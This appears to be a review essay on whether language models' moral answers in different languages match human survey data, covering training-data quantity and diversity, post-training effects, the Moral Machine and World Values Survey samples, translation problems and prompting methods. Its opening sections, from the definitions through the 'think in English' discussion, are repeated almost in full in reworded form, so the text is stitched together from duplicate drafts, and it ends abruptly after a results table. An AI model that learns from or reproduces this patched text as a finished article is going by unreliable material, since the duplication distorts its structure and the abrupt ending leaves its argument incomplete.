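# Agreement between language models' moral answers and human surveys in each language, and the effect of training data

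## What is being compared, and the claim about training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer moral questions in dozens of languages. Researchers compare those answers with the ones people give in the same languages in surveys and experiments. *Agreement* means how closely the two sets of answers match. Much of the literature calls this "alignment", a word that can suggest approval. The people who gave the human answers make up the human reference sample.

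*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) compares language models' moral answers with people's. In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it will kill either a boy or an elderly man. The model has to say which of them the car should save. It gets the same dilemma in German, Chinese and Swahili, three of the 107 languages in the dataset. The human answers come from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment that gathered about 40 million responses worldwide.

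The comparison uses *moral preferences* rather than single replies, which provide little information. A moral preference is how often a respondent, human or model, picks one side of a given trade-off, such as the young over the old.

Comparing a model's Swahili answers with those of Swahili speakers, the obvious group, already involves a choice about whose preferences the answers should resemble. Swahili is a main language of both Tanzania and Kenya, and German is spoken in Germany, Austria and much of Switzerland. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, treat languages and cultures as only roughly equivalent, and suspect that a model blends the many places where people write Arabic, English or Chinese. They still compare by language because they have no better way to separate cultural contexts inside one model.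 Someone else might want the model to give the same answer in every language, or whichever answer is morally right. A human sample can't settle which of these goals is correct, because it only shows how close the model's answers are to those of a particular group of people.

### Where a model's answers come from

A language model computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, the *pretraining corpus*, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that the words that came next in the corpus receive higher probabilities. If the corpus contains many passages in which people treat a child's death as worse than an old man's, that pattern can affect the model's predictions like any other, without anyone having to write it down as a norm.

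The *language mixture* is the share of each language in the corpus. These shares are usually very uneven. A language with share *s* in a corpus of *N* words contributes *s* × *N* words, so developers can give a model more Swahili by raising Swahili's share or by enlarging the whole corpus. XLM-R, a multilingual model that Hämmerl and colleagues tested, was trained on 5.4 gigabytes of Arabic and 4.4 of Czech, while the Arabic-only and Czech-only models they compared it with were trained on 24 and 80 gigabytes, respectively.

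A pretrained model can continue text but is a poor assistant, so developers make it a better one through further training, called *post-training*. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. They often follow this with preference optimization, which trains the model using human or machine judgments about which of two responses is better. Both steps can change how the model answers moral questions.

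A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text, however many people speak it. There is no agreed cut-off. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 research papers, found that data was the most common criterion, but some papers used the number of speakers, the lack of software tools or the shortage of experts. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, draw the line at 0.1% of the world's websites, a share that only 38 of more than 7,000 languages exceed. In August 2026, English was used on 49.5% of websites, Spanish on 6.0% and German on 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*.

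Ranking languages by number of speakers gives a very different order from ranking them by amount of text. In Kazemi and colleagues' table, Hindi has 350 million native speakers and 0.04% of websites, while German has 95 million speakers and 5.4%. Greek counts as high-resource with 13.5 million speakers. Swahili has 0.0015% of websites and 5.3 million native speakers, not counting the many people who speak it as a second language. So a study that ranks languages by speakers tests something different from one that ranks them by text, even if both use the term "low-resource". Website counts are also only a rough measure of training data, because sites vary widely in how much text they hold and developers filter what they collect.

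### Three questions that are easy to run together

A model's moral answers raise three questions: does the model answer differently in different languages, do its answers in a language match those of that language's speakers, and is the match equally good for every language? A yes to one implies nothing about the other two, as the invented figures below show. Each figure is the percentage of dilemmas in which the respondent spares the younger person.

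| | German | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Model with one answer for all languages | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Model that varies in the wrong direction | 55 | 85 | 50 |
| Model that fits only two languages | 75 | 65 | 95 |

The model with one answer for all languages is never more than five points from the speakers, because the three populations happen to give similar answers. The model that varies in the wrong direction is sensitive to language and treats all the languages equally, but it is 20 points from the speakers in each one. The model that fits only two languages would appear to match speakers very well in a study that left out Swahili.

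Hämmerl and colleagues found that the models they tested had somewhat different moral associations in different languages, but that these differences did not necessarily match the differences among people. A chatbot's giving different moral answers in different languages is therefore not evidence that it has adapted to its users.

### The claim, in two parts

The claim about training data concerns the second and third questions, how closely the answers match and how evenly. Aksoy (2024) makes this claim in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, after giving four models a 36-item moral questionnaire in eight languages and comparing their answers with human ones in six of them. Aksoy concluded that agreement was generally stronger for models with larger and more diverse training data, and particularly in well-represented languages such as English. This conclusion combines a comparison between models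 with a separate comparison between languages.

- **Quantity:** the more text in a language a model learns from, the closer its moral answers in that language come to those of the speakers.
- **Diversity:** a model that learns from more languages, and from more kinds of source, agrees better with people than one that learns from fewer.

If more training data in a language makes a model's moral answers agree better with those of its speakers, the answers will match speakers of low-resource languages less well. Aksoy offered training data as an explanation for differences among four finished models but did not vary the data. The models also differed in size, design and post-training, so their ranking can't show which factor caused the differences.

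The argument that the quantity of training data matters assumes that text reflects the norms of the people who wrote it. With enough Swahili text, a model can learn what Swahili writers tend to praise and condemn. Kazemi and colleagues expect diminishing returns, so they measure the amount of text on a logarithmic scale, where an increase from 1,000 websites to 10,000 counts as much as an increase from 10,000 to 100,000.

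When a language has little training text, a multilingual model probably draws on what it learned from the dominant language. This is partly intended, because it lets a single model serve languages with too little text to train a model of their own. But opinions may carry over along with grammar and facts.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) provides some evidence for a mechanism. It used a technique that estimates which word a model would predict partway through its computation. In French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, the internal state for words that carry much of the meaning was first close to English and only later moved to the target language. I would be cautious here, because a model can represent a concept in an English-like form without reproducing English speakers' opinions about it.

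## What is being compared, and the claim about training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer moral questions in dozens of languages. Researchers compare those answers with the ones people give in the same languages in surveys and experiments. *Agreement* means how closely the two sets of answers match. Many papers use the term "alignment" instead, which suggests approval. The people whose answers are used in the comparison are the human reference sample.

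*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) compares models' answers to moral dilemmas with human answers. In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it will kill either a boy or an elderly man. The model has to say which of them the car should save. The dataset presents the same dilemma in 107 languages, including German, Chinese and Swahili. The human answers come from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment that gathered about 40 million responses worldwide.

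The comparison uses *moral preferences* because a single reply reveals little. A moral preference is how often a respondent, human or model, picks one side of a trade-off, such as favoring the young over the old.

Expecting a model's Swahili answers to resemble the preferences of Swahili speakers is an obvious choice, but still a choice. Those speakers don't all live in one country. Swahili is a main language of both Tanzania and Kenya, just as German is of Germany, Austria and much of Switzerland. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) treat languages and cultures as only roughly equivalent, and suspect that a model blends the many places where people write Arabic, English or Chinese. They still compare by language because they lack a better way to separate cultural contexts within one model. Others might want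 the model to give the same answer in every language, or the morally right answer. A human sample can show how close the model's answers are to those of a particular group, but not which of these goals is right.

### Where a model's answers come from

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, the *pretraining corpus*, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that the words that came next in the text receive higher probabilities. Nobody has to write down any moral norms at this stage. If the corpus contains many passages in which people treat a child's death as worse than an old man's, that pattern can affect the model's predictions, as any other pattern can.

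The *language mixture* is the share of each language in the corpus. A language with share *s* in a corpus of *N* words contributes *s* × *N* words, so developers can give a model more Swahili either by raising Swahili's share or by enlarging the whole corpus. The amount of text in a given language can be small. XLM-R, a multilingual model that Hämmerl and colleagues tested, was trained on 5.4 gigabytes of Arabic and 4.4 of Czech, while the single-language models they compared it with were trained on 24 and 80 gigabytes, respectively.

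After pretraining, a language model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* is the further training that makes it a good one. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. They often follow this with preference optimization, which uses human or machine judgments about which of two responses is better. Both steps can change how the model answers moral questions.

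A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text, however many people speak it. There is no agreed cut-off. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 research papers, found that data was the most common criterion, though some papers used the number of speakers or the lack of software tools. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, set the cut-off at 0.1% of the world's websites, which only 38 of more than 7,000 languages exceed. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of sites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%.

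Ranking languages by number of speakers gives a very different order. In Kazemi and colleagues' table, Hindi has 350 million native speakers and 0.04% of websites, while German has 95 million speakers and 5.4%. Greek has 13.5 million speakers but counts as high-resource. Swahili has 0.0015% of websites and 5.3 million native speakers, not counting the many people who speak it as a second language. So a study that ranks languages by speakers tests something different from one that ranks them by text, even if both use the phrase "low-resource". Website counts only approximate the amount of text, since sites vary greatly in length.

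### Three questions that are easy to run together

Does a model answer differently in different languages? Do its answers in a language match those of that language's speakers? Is the match equally good for every language? A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the others, as the invented figures below show. Each figure is the percentage of dilemmas in which the respondent spares the younger person.

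| | German | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Model with one answer for all languages | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Model that varies in the wrong direction | 55 | 85 | 50 |
| Model that fits only two languages | 75 | 65 | 95 |

The model with one answer for all languages is never more than five points from the speakers, because the three populations happen to be similar. The model that varies in the wrong direction is sensitive to language, but it is 20 points from the speakers in all three languages. The model that fits only two languages would score very well in a study that left out Swahili.

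Hämmerl and colleagues found that the models they tested showed somewhat different moral associations in different languages, but that these differences did not necessarily match the differences among people. So a change in a chatbot's moral answers between languages is not evidence that those answers match its users' views.

### The claim, in two parts

The claim about training data concerns the quality of the match and its evenness across languages. A clear statement of it comes from Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, who gave four models a 36-item moral questionnaire in eight languages and compared their answers with human ones in six of them. Aksoy concluded that agreement was generally stronger for models with larger and more diverse training data, particularly in well-represented languages such as English. That conclusion contains two separate ideas:

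- Quantity: the more text in a language a model learns from, the closer its moral answers in that language come to those of the speakers.
- Diversity: a model that learns from more languages, and from more kinds of source, agrees better with people than one that learns from fewer.

If the claim about data quantity is right, speakers of low-resource languages get a worse match. But Aksoy offered training data as an explanation for differences among four finished models, without varying the data. The models came from different developers and differed in design and training methods, so their ranking can't isolate any one cause.

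The argument that more training text helps assumes that text carries the norms of the people who wrote it. With enough Swahili text, a model can learn what Swahili writers tend to praise and condemn. Kazemi and colleagues expect diminishing returns, so they measure the amount of text on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1,000 websites to 10,000 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

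When a language has little training text, a model most likely draws on what it learned from the dominant language. Developers rely on this transfer up to a point, because it spares them from building a separate model for each language. The worry is that opinions carry over along with grammar and facts.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) offers some evidence for a mechanism. It used a technique that identifies the word a model is closest to producing partway through its computation. With French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, the internal state for meaning-laden words was first close to English and only later moved to the target language. This doesn't show that models borrow English speakers' morals, since a concept can pass through an English-like stage without bringing those speakers' opinions about it.

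The evidence on moral judgments is less clear. Hämmerl and colleagues scored verbs from bad to good in each language and correlated the scores with the English ones. For German, the correlation was 0.95 within the multilingual model and 0.89 between separate German and English models. For Chinese, the figures were 0.94 and 0.91. They suspect interference from English. Yet the correlation was no higher in the multilingual model for Arabic (0.86 in both cases) or Czech (0.90 against 0.92), the two languages with the least text in that model. This is the opposite of what we would expect if English filled gaps left by scarce training data. Aksoy concluded that models do not impose English norms uniformly, because scores varied with both language and model. But most of the differences between English and the other languages were small, as they would also be if English norms had spread.

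Diversity needs its own argument, because a large amount of text can still lack variety. *Lost in Translation* (2023) points out that text in low-resource languages tends to come from fewer kinds of source, and that the Bible is overrepresented in the non-English data. More scripture would increase the amount of text but add little about how present-day speakers argue over inheritance, policing or driverless cars.

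*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to tag 5.6 million pieces of data for cultural content. As more languages were counted, the data covered more places, but the overall proportion of cultural material stopped rising. How people had gathered the data mattered more. In a collection written by a large multilingual community, 68% of the material was cultural. Aksoy notes that adding languages can also leave smaller ones poorly represented, because a model has to divide its limited capacity among them. In a corpus of fixed size, each added language also leaves less room for the others.

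### Why the claim might fail

Post-training may override what a model learned from its corpus. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned the same small Llama model on each of two popular datasets and asked it about immigration. Training on real conversations with a chatbot raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on synthetic task instructions barely changed that probability and raised support for immigration by 0.15. Standard preference optimization afterwards changed little.

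Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups disagree. By changing only the mix of opinions in the fine-tuning data, they produced versions of one model that ranged from never agreeing with the Democratic majority to agreeing with it 99% of the time. On questions that the training covered, the models also exaggerated any imbalance in the data. These experiments tested opinions and did not compare languages, but they show that a comparatively short stage of training can thoroughly change a model's answers.

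If that happens in ordinary products, the amount of Swahili in the pretraining corpus could matter very little. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of their pretraining sample, but in only 12% of an instruction dataset and under 1% of a reasoning dataset, the kinds of data used in post-training. Their human checkers often disagreed about what counts as cultural, so the percentages are rough, but tagging errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop. It is less clear whether post-training with so little cultural material weakens the norms a model learned in pretraining or leaves them unchanged.

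Pretraining and post-training probably both contribute. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of 14 models, with and without post-training. It found that models come to organize moral concepts much as humans do during pretraining, and that post-training then changes parts of that organization. The balance between the stages may also differ by language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in one model's moral answers to its training text. Most matches came from pretraining, but the share from later stages was higher for non-English answers. This could be merely because later data is written in the style of an explanation, regardless of where the model learned the moral content.

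The text written in a language may also not represent the people who speak it. Kazemi and colleagues name Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan among the countries whose survey answers a model matched worst, and report that three of the four score below 50 out of 100 on internet freedom. People in countries with low scores may tell an interviewer things they would not post online. Even without censorship, the people who write most online text differ from the population as a whole in age, class and gender.

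Some of the text has no local author because it was machine-translated. According to *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), machine translation accounts for much of the translated web content in lower-resource languages. A limited check suggested that the originals were often low-quality English pages, probably written to earn advertising money. Doubling the amount of text in such a language in a corpus could therefore add mostly translated English content.

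A more capable model doesn't necessarily match human moral answers more closely. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models moved further from a nationally representative human sample as their capabilities grew. This doesn't refute the claim about the quantity of training data, because capability is not the same thing as the amount of text in a language.

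These possibilities lead to different predictions. If agreement depends mainly on the quantity of text in a language, it should rise when developers add more and change nothing else. If it depends mainly on post-training, two assistants built on the same pretrained model could differ widely. If online text misrepresents a language's speakers, adding more of it should bring a model's answers closer to those of people who write online, but no closer to those of a representative national sample, and possibly further away.

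### Agreement describes, it does not endorse

Even perfect agreement with the speakers of a language might not be desirable. Some of the trolley dilemmas involve a choice between saving an executive and saving a homeless person. If people in the reference sample spare the executive more often, a model that does the same will score higher than one that treats the two lives as equal. Kazemi and colleagues raise the harder case of societies whose prevailing values penalize a minority, such as LGBTQ+ people in Islamic autocracies. They ask whether a model should reproduce those values, and who would decide that it should "be better".

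Jin and colleagues write in their ethics statement that their human data describe how people responded and "cannot (and should not) prescribe how the system should act". They call the data the "ground truth" for the comparison, but not in the usual machine-learning sense of correct answers. They add that a higher score for a particular culture "may or may not be desirable", and that what counts as success depends on what the developers intend.

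A low score also doesn't prove that the model is wrong. It does mean that someone who asks for advice in that language may get an answer that few people around them would give, and they may have no way of noticing. A population's average can also hide disagreement within it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they represent each group by its majority answer, which makes a group that splits 51 to 49 look the same as one that is nearly unanimous. A model can therefore match a country's majority answer while disagreeing with almost half the people there.

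## Who the human samples represent

A majority answer also depends on who took part. Most of the human answers compared with models' answers come from three sources: the Moral Machine website, the World Values Survey (WVS) with its European counterpart, and the MFQ-2, the 36-item moral questionnaire that Aksoy gave to language models. The Moral Machine accepted answers from anyone who visited the site. The WVS draws random national samples, and the MFQ-2 data come from online surveys.

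### Visitors to the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gathered roughly 40 million decisions from visitors to a game-like website. In each session, a visitor judged 13 unavoidable crashes. Two crashes tested each of six trade-offs: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The remaining crash was random. Visitors then saw how their choices compared with other people's and could share the result on social media. The team wanted the site to go viral because using such a complicated design with representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been nearly impossible.

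Worldwide, visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared the young about three times in four.

Rahwan (2018), in *Reporting Summary*, a form that accompanied the article, reports 2.3 million visitors, of whom 586,000 gave their demographic details. Only 27% of those were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The survey was optional, so the make-up of the other visitors is unknown, although their moral choices were much like those of the people who filled it in.

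In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, a second study from the same website, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put three classic trolley problems to 70,000 people. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered the demographic survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education. They also leaned left and secular. In the average country, 51% of participants would push a large man off a footbridge to save five others. The authors note that the makeup of their sample could explain this high figure.

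The skew may matter less than it seems for the self-driving car dilemmas. Awad and colleagues looked at age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and found that none reversed any of the preferences. Men, for example, favored sparing women, though less strongly than women did. The site's data also seem to reflect real differences between countries. The further a country's culture is from that of the United States, as measured by the WVS, the more its visitors' choices tended to differ from Americans' (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence about the pattern across countries, but weaker evidence that the percentage for any one country is right.

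The team kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, which had between 101 and 448,125 each. If 101 people each finish one session, they make 202 choices about age. If those choices split evenly, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. In the largest country, it is about a tenth of a point. These margins cover only chance variation among people who visit the site, not the difference between those visitors and everyone else. Adding another million visitors of the same kind would not reduce that difference.

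The format is a separate problem, because visitors had to choose one group or the other and couldn't ask the car to ignore age or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a different format and concluded that the trolley-type choice had produced the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. If they are right, even a perfect sample of a country would show only how its people choose when forced to, not what they want from self-driving cars.

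### What reweighting can repair

Researchers often correct a lopsided sample by *post-stratification*: they sort respondents into groups, then give each group the weight it has in the census. Suppose a website attracts 750 men and 250 women from a country that is half female, and that 80% of the men and 60% of the women spare the younger person. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Respondents | Spare the younger person | Weight per respondent | Weighted number |
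|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 750 | 80% | 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 | 500 |
| Women | 250 | 60% | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 | 500 |

The raw average is 75%. Weighting lowers it to 70%, because each woman now counts three times as much as each man. Weighting also reduces precision, so the sample of 1,000 is only about as informative as an unweighted sample of 750.

Reweighting assumes that the women who visited the site answer like the women who didn't. If only 40% of all women in the country would spare the younger person, and the men's figure is right, the true average is 60%, but reweighting still gives 70%. It also can't correct for a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to weight.

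Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match the census. They divided them by age, gender, income and education into 300 cells, of which 20, covering less than 4% of the census population, were empty. Reweighting the rest changed little except the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. They acknowledge that the method relies on a strong assumption and would have to be repeated for the other 129 countries. The United States is also an easy case, because most Americans are online and the site was in English from the first day. In a country where few people have internet access, visitors to the site are likely to differ from other people of the same age and sex in more ways than a census records.

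### Random national samples, and an online questionnaire

The WVS samples the general population instead of relying on volunteers. According to Kazemi and colleagues, it began in 1981 and has since covered nearly 100 countries. Its seventh wave ran in 66 countries between 2018 and 2023, with a random sample of adults in each. Random sampling can select people who would never look for a moral quiz, and interviewers can reach those who are never online. The European Values Study works in much the same way within Europe and shares many of the questions.

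Even in a random sample, some people refuse to take part, and others may be careful about what they tell a stranger, especially under an authoritarian government. Surveys also leave out some questions in some countries. Kazemi and colleagues found 18 of their selected questions missing from the survey in China, including ones about elections and civil war. They dropped another 17 that had no results in at least one country, such as Iran, Zimbabwe, Tajikistan or Nigeria.

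The MFQ-2 measures how much people value care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Mohammad Atari and colleagues developed it because psychologists had relied too heavily on Western, educated and rich populations. According to *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), they began with more than 100 candidate statements and tested them in the United States and India. In further rounds, they added people from Iran, Ecuador and China and cut the list to 50. They then gave those 50 statements to 3,902 people in 19 nations, an average of about 205 per nation, and kept 36.

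People outside the West helped shape the questions, which is a strength, but that doesn't make the respondents typical of their countries. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that their data, from 25 populations and seven languages, cover only people "educated enough to complete the surveys online".

The make-up of the sample probably matters a good deal for this questionnaire. Religious people scored higher on loyalty, authority, purity and equality, and conservatives scored higher than liberals on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality. If online respondents are more secular than the national population, the averages for loyalty, authority and purity will be too low. A model that matched the true national average would then appear to exaggerate all three.

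### People by country, models by language

The Moral Machine recorded each visitor's country from their IP address. Language models have no country, so researchers vary the language of the question instead. It is difficult to match survey answers grouped by country with model answers grouped by language.

Awad and colleagues offered the site in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Jin and colleagues questioned their models in 107. A Kenyan visitor could not have used the site in Swahili, so any human answers that represent Swahili speakers come from people who used another language or just looked at the pictures. Visitors saw pictures by default and a written description only if they clicked a button, whereas the models received only text. Visitors who clicked showed somewhat stronger preferences.

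For countries with several languages, Jin and colleagues describe a weighted average. They take the model's misalignment score in each language, meaning its distance from the human preferences, and weight it by the number of speakers. Their languages for Switzerland are German, French and Italian. If the scores were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the shares of speakers 65%, 25% and 10%, the Swiss score would be

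0.65 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.49.

The weighting applies only to the model's answers. The Swiss human preferences are a single set, so the calculation can't show whether the model's French answers match the preferences of French-speaking Swiss people.

It is also unclear how far this procedure affects the main results. Jin and colleagues present it in the body of the paper as part of their method, but in an appendix they write that they did not use the country-to-language mapping in the main analysis, and they "tentatively suggest" the same weighting to future researchers. It is therefore hard to tell exactly which people a given language's score refers to.

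The mapping of countries to languages is rough. India is mapped only to Hindi and English, although the dataset also includes Tamil, Telugu and Marathi. Senegal is mapped only to French. Ethiopia is mapped only to Oromo, which is not one of the 107 languages, even though Amharic is.

Languages that many countries share cause the opposite problem. Awad and colleagues grouped countries by their moral preferences into three large clusters, called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Latin American countries fell in the Southern cluster, where people showed an especially strong preference for sparing the young, women, the fit and people of high status. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues note that Spain is in the Western cluster, next to Portugal.

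An average for "Spanish speakers" hides that split. If 60% of Spaniards and 80% of Latin Americans spare the younger person, and Latin Americans outnumber Spaniards nine to one, the average is 78%. A model that spares the younger person 78% of the time in Spanish would match that average perfectly but be 18 points away from Spaniards. The question doesn't indicate which group the model should resemble because, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, the translation tool they used doesn't distinguish the Spanish of Spain from that of Mexico, or British English from American.

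The WVS records the language of each interview, so researchers can match respondents to languages more cleanly. Kazemi and colleagues, who mainly studied how agreement relates to a language's presence on the web, grouped respondents into country-language pairs, such as Kenyans interviewed in Swahili. They mostly chose languages with one main country, such as Indonesian, Burmese and Shona, to avoid mixing the values of several countries.

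This compares people and models in the same language, but with smaller human samples. Kazemi and colleagues averaged about 1,400 respondents per pair and accepted pairs with as few as 175. The margin of error on an evenly split yes-or-no question is about seven points with 175 respondents and under three with 1,400.

A random sample of Kenyan adults represents the country's adults as a whole, but those in the sample who took the interview in Swahili may differ in education or region from those who took it in English. They are probably a fair sample of Kenyans who would choose Swahili for an interview, a slightly different group from all Kenyans who speak it.

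### The same question in different words

Even when a survey samples the right people, its questions may differ between languages. Kazemi and colleagues asked native speakers to compare the English WVS questionnaire with the version in their own language. One English statement reads "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer," but the Vietnamese version is about a mother who spends too much time working. Someone who sees nothing wrong with mothers having jobs could agree with the Vietnamese version. The reviewer also felt the Vietnamese text implied that men do business better than women.

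The Hausa version's word for crime, *ta'addanci*, means terrorism. The Swahili version uses *imani*, which the reviewer said doesn't fully imply religion. The Shona reviewer found some wording unfamiliar and not quite right.

How much this distorts the results depends on the comparison. Kazemi and colleagues gave the model the same wording that people in each country had heard, flaws included. Comparing Vietnamese people with a model answering in Vietnamese is therefore fair, because both responded to "too much time". Comparisons between languages are unfair because the wording could be the reason Vietnamese respondents agree with the statement more than Americans do, if they do. A model that gives the same answer in both languages might then seem insensitive to cultural differences when it has only failed to reflect a difference in translation.

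The trolley comparison is less protected against translation errors. The Moral Machine team had two bilingual native speakers translate the site into each language and then back into English, a standard way to catch changes in meaning. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate for their dilemmas and had people check the quality in 44 of the 107 languages. A choice between saving a boy and saving an elderly man is harder to mistranslate than a question about faith or crime. But a translation error in these dilemmas affects only the model's answers, and it counts as a moral disagreement.

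### Does a country have one moral view?

These comparisons usually measure a model against the average human answer. Like a majority answer, an average can hide disagreement. If half a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 10, the mean is 5.5, and a model that always picks the middle will match it well. Kazemi and colleagues measured the spread of answers in each language and found it notably high for English.

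Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, approach the problem with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for estimating how far a group shares one set of answers. They applied it to WVS data from ten countries. The method first correlates every respondent's answers with every other respondent's. It then looks for independent patterns, or factors, that could account for those correlations. Each factor has an eigenvalue, *λ*, which measures how much it accounts for, and the strength of the consensus is the share that belongs to the largest:

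*λ*₁ / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ)

This share is high when people differ only a little from a common view, and tends to be lower when a country has two camps with different outlooks or no common outlook. Consensus is therefore a matter of degree, and its strength can vary by subject.

Pothugunta and Lalor calculated the same share for the answers of ten language models, each prompted in six ways to answer as someone from the country. On ethical values, the models' answers had less common structure than people's. The gap was 0.22 in five ethnically uniform countries, such as Japan and Germany, and 0.10 in five more diverse ones, such as Peru and the United States. On religious values, the models' answers had more common structure than people's, by about 0.17 in both groups. So people in these countries seem to share something on ethics that the models didn't reproduce. But these figures measure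 the difference between models and people, not how united Germans or Peruvians are.

I also would not treat the consensus answer as representative of a country's views. The method gives more weight to respondents who agree with the common pattern, so dissenters count for less than they would in a plain average. Pothugunta and Lalor also removed respondents who had skipped questions, which is normal for this kind of analysis, but on sensitive subjects the people who decline to answer may be the ones who disagree.

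### Who can claim the word "representative"

Of these sources, only the WVS and the European Values Study can reasonably be said to represent a country's adults. They represent the speakers of a language only when most of those speakers live in the countries surveyed and took the interview in that language. The MFQ-2 data represent people with enough education and internet access to fill in a long questionnaire. The Moral Machine data represent the people who played it, whom Awad and colleagues liken to the tech-savvy public interested in driverless cars. Rahwan's description of the sample as "representative of a subset of the full population" would apply to any sample.

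The choice of sample could change the measured effect of training data. Kenyans who played the Moral Machine probably have more in common with the people who write online text than other Kenyans do. A model could therefore appear to agree equally well with Swahili and German speakers when researchers use Moral Machine players, but clearly less well with Swahili speakers when they use a national sample.

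## How answers are drawn from models and scored against people

Researchers have no standard way to get answers from a model or to measure how far those answers are from people's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies that put survey-style questions to language models. The studies used eight different measures of agreement, and some took one answer per question while others took 100.

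### Four requests that sound alike

A researcher who wants to compare a model with Kenyans can ask it for four different things:

| What the model gives | Example | What a match with Kenyans would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Its own choice | "Whom should the car save?", in Swahili | Swahili alone brings out answers like theirs |
| The answer of a person from a named country | "Answer as if you are from Kenya." | The model can imitate a Kenyan |
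| An estimate of the average answer | "What share of Kenyans would save the boy?" | The model can predict survey results in Kenya |
| A set of imagined respondents | "List the answers of 30 Kenyans." | The model can reproduce disagreement among Kenyans |

Jin and colleagues ask for the model's own choice. Their prompt for the self-driving car dilemma ends with an unfinished sentence about whom the car "should save", which the model completes. The prompt doesn't mention a country or anyone else's opinion. The unfinished sentence makes it harder for the model to refuse, as many newer models do when a choice involves human lives. Calling the answer the model's "own choice" doesn't imply that the model has opinions.

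To get the answer of a person from a named country, researchers usually give the model a *persona*, a character to play. They can also ask the model to estimate people's answers. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, for example, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the average rating that people in each of 90 societies had given to 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various settings.

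Researchers get a set of imagined respondents in two ways. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had a model write 30 answers in a row, as if drawn from a group such as Democrats. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) described 63 types of person by country, sex, age and education, and had the model answer repeatedly as each one.

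### The requests bring out different answers

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested several of these requests on the same 101 WVS questions, in 13 combinations of language and country. They first asked each question in plain English, then checked whether other wordings brought the model's answers closer to those of the matching WVS respondents. One wording changed only the language. Three others, also in the local language, named a country as the user's home, as a persona's home, or in a request to predict how someone from there would answer. In the table, 0 means the answers were as close as those to the plain English question, and a negative figure means they were further away.

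| | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

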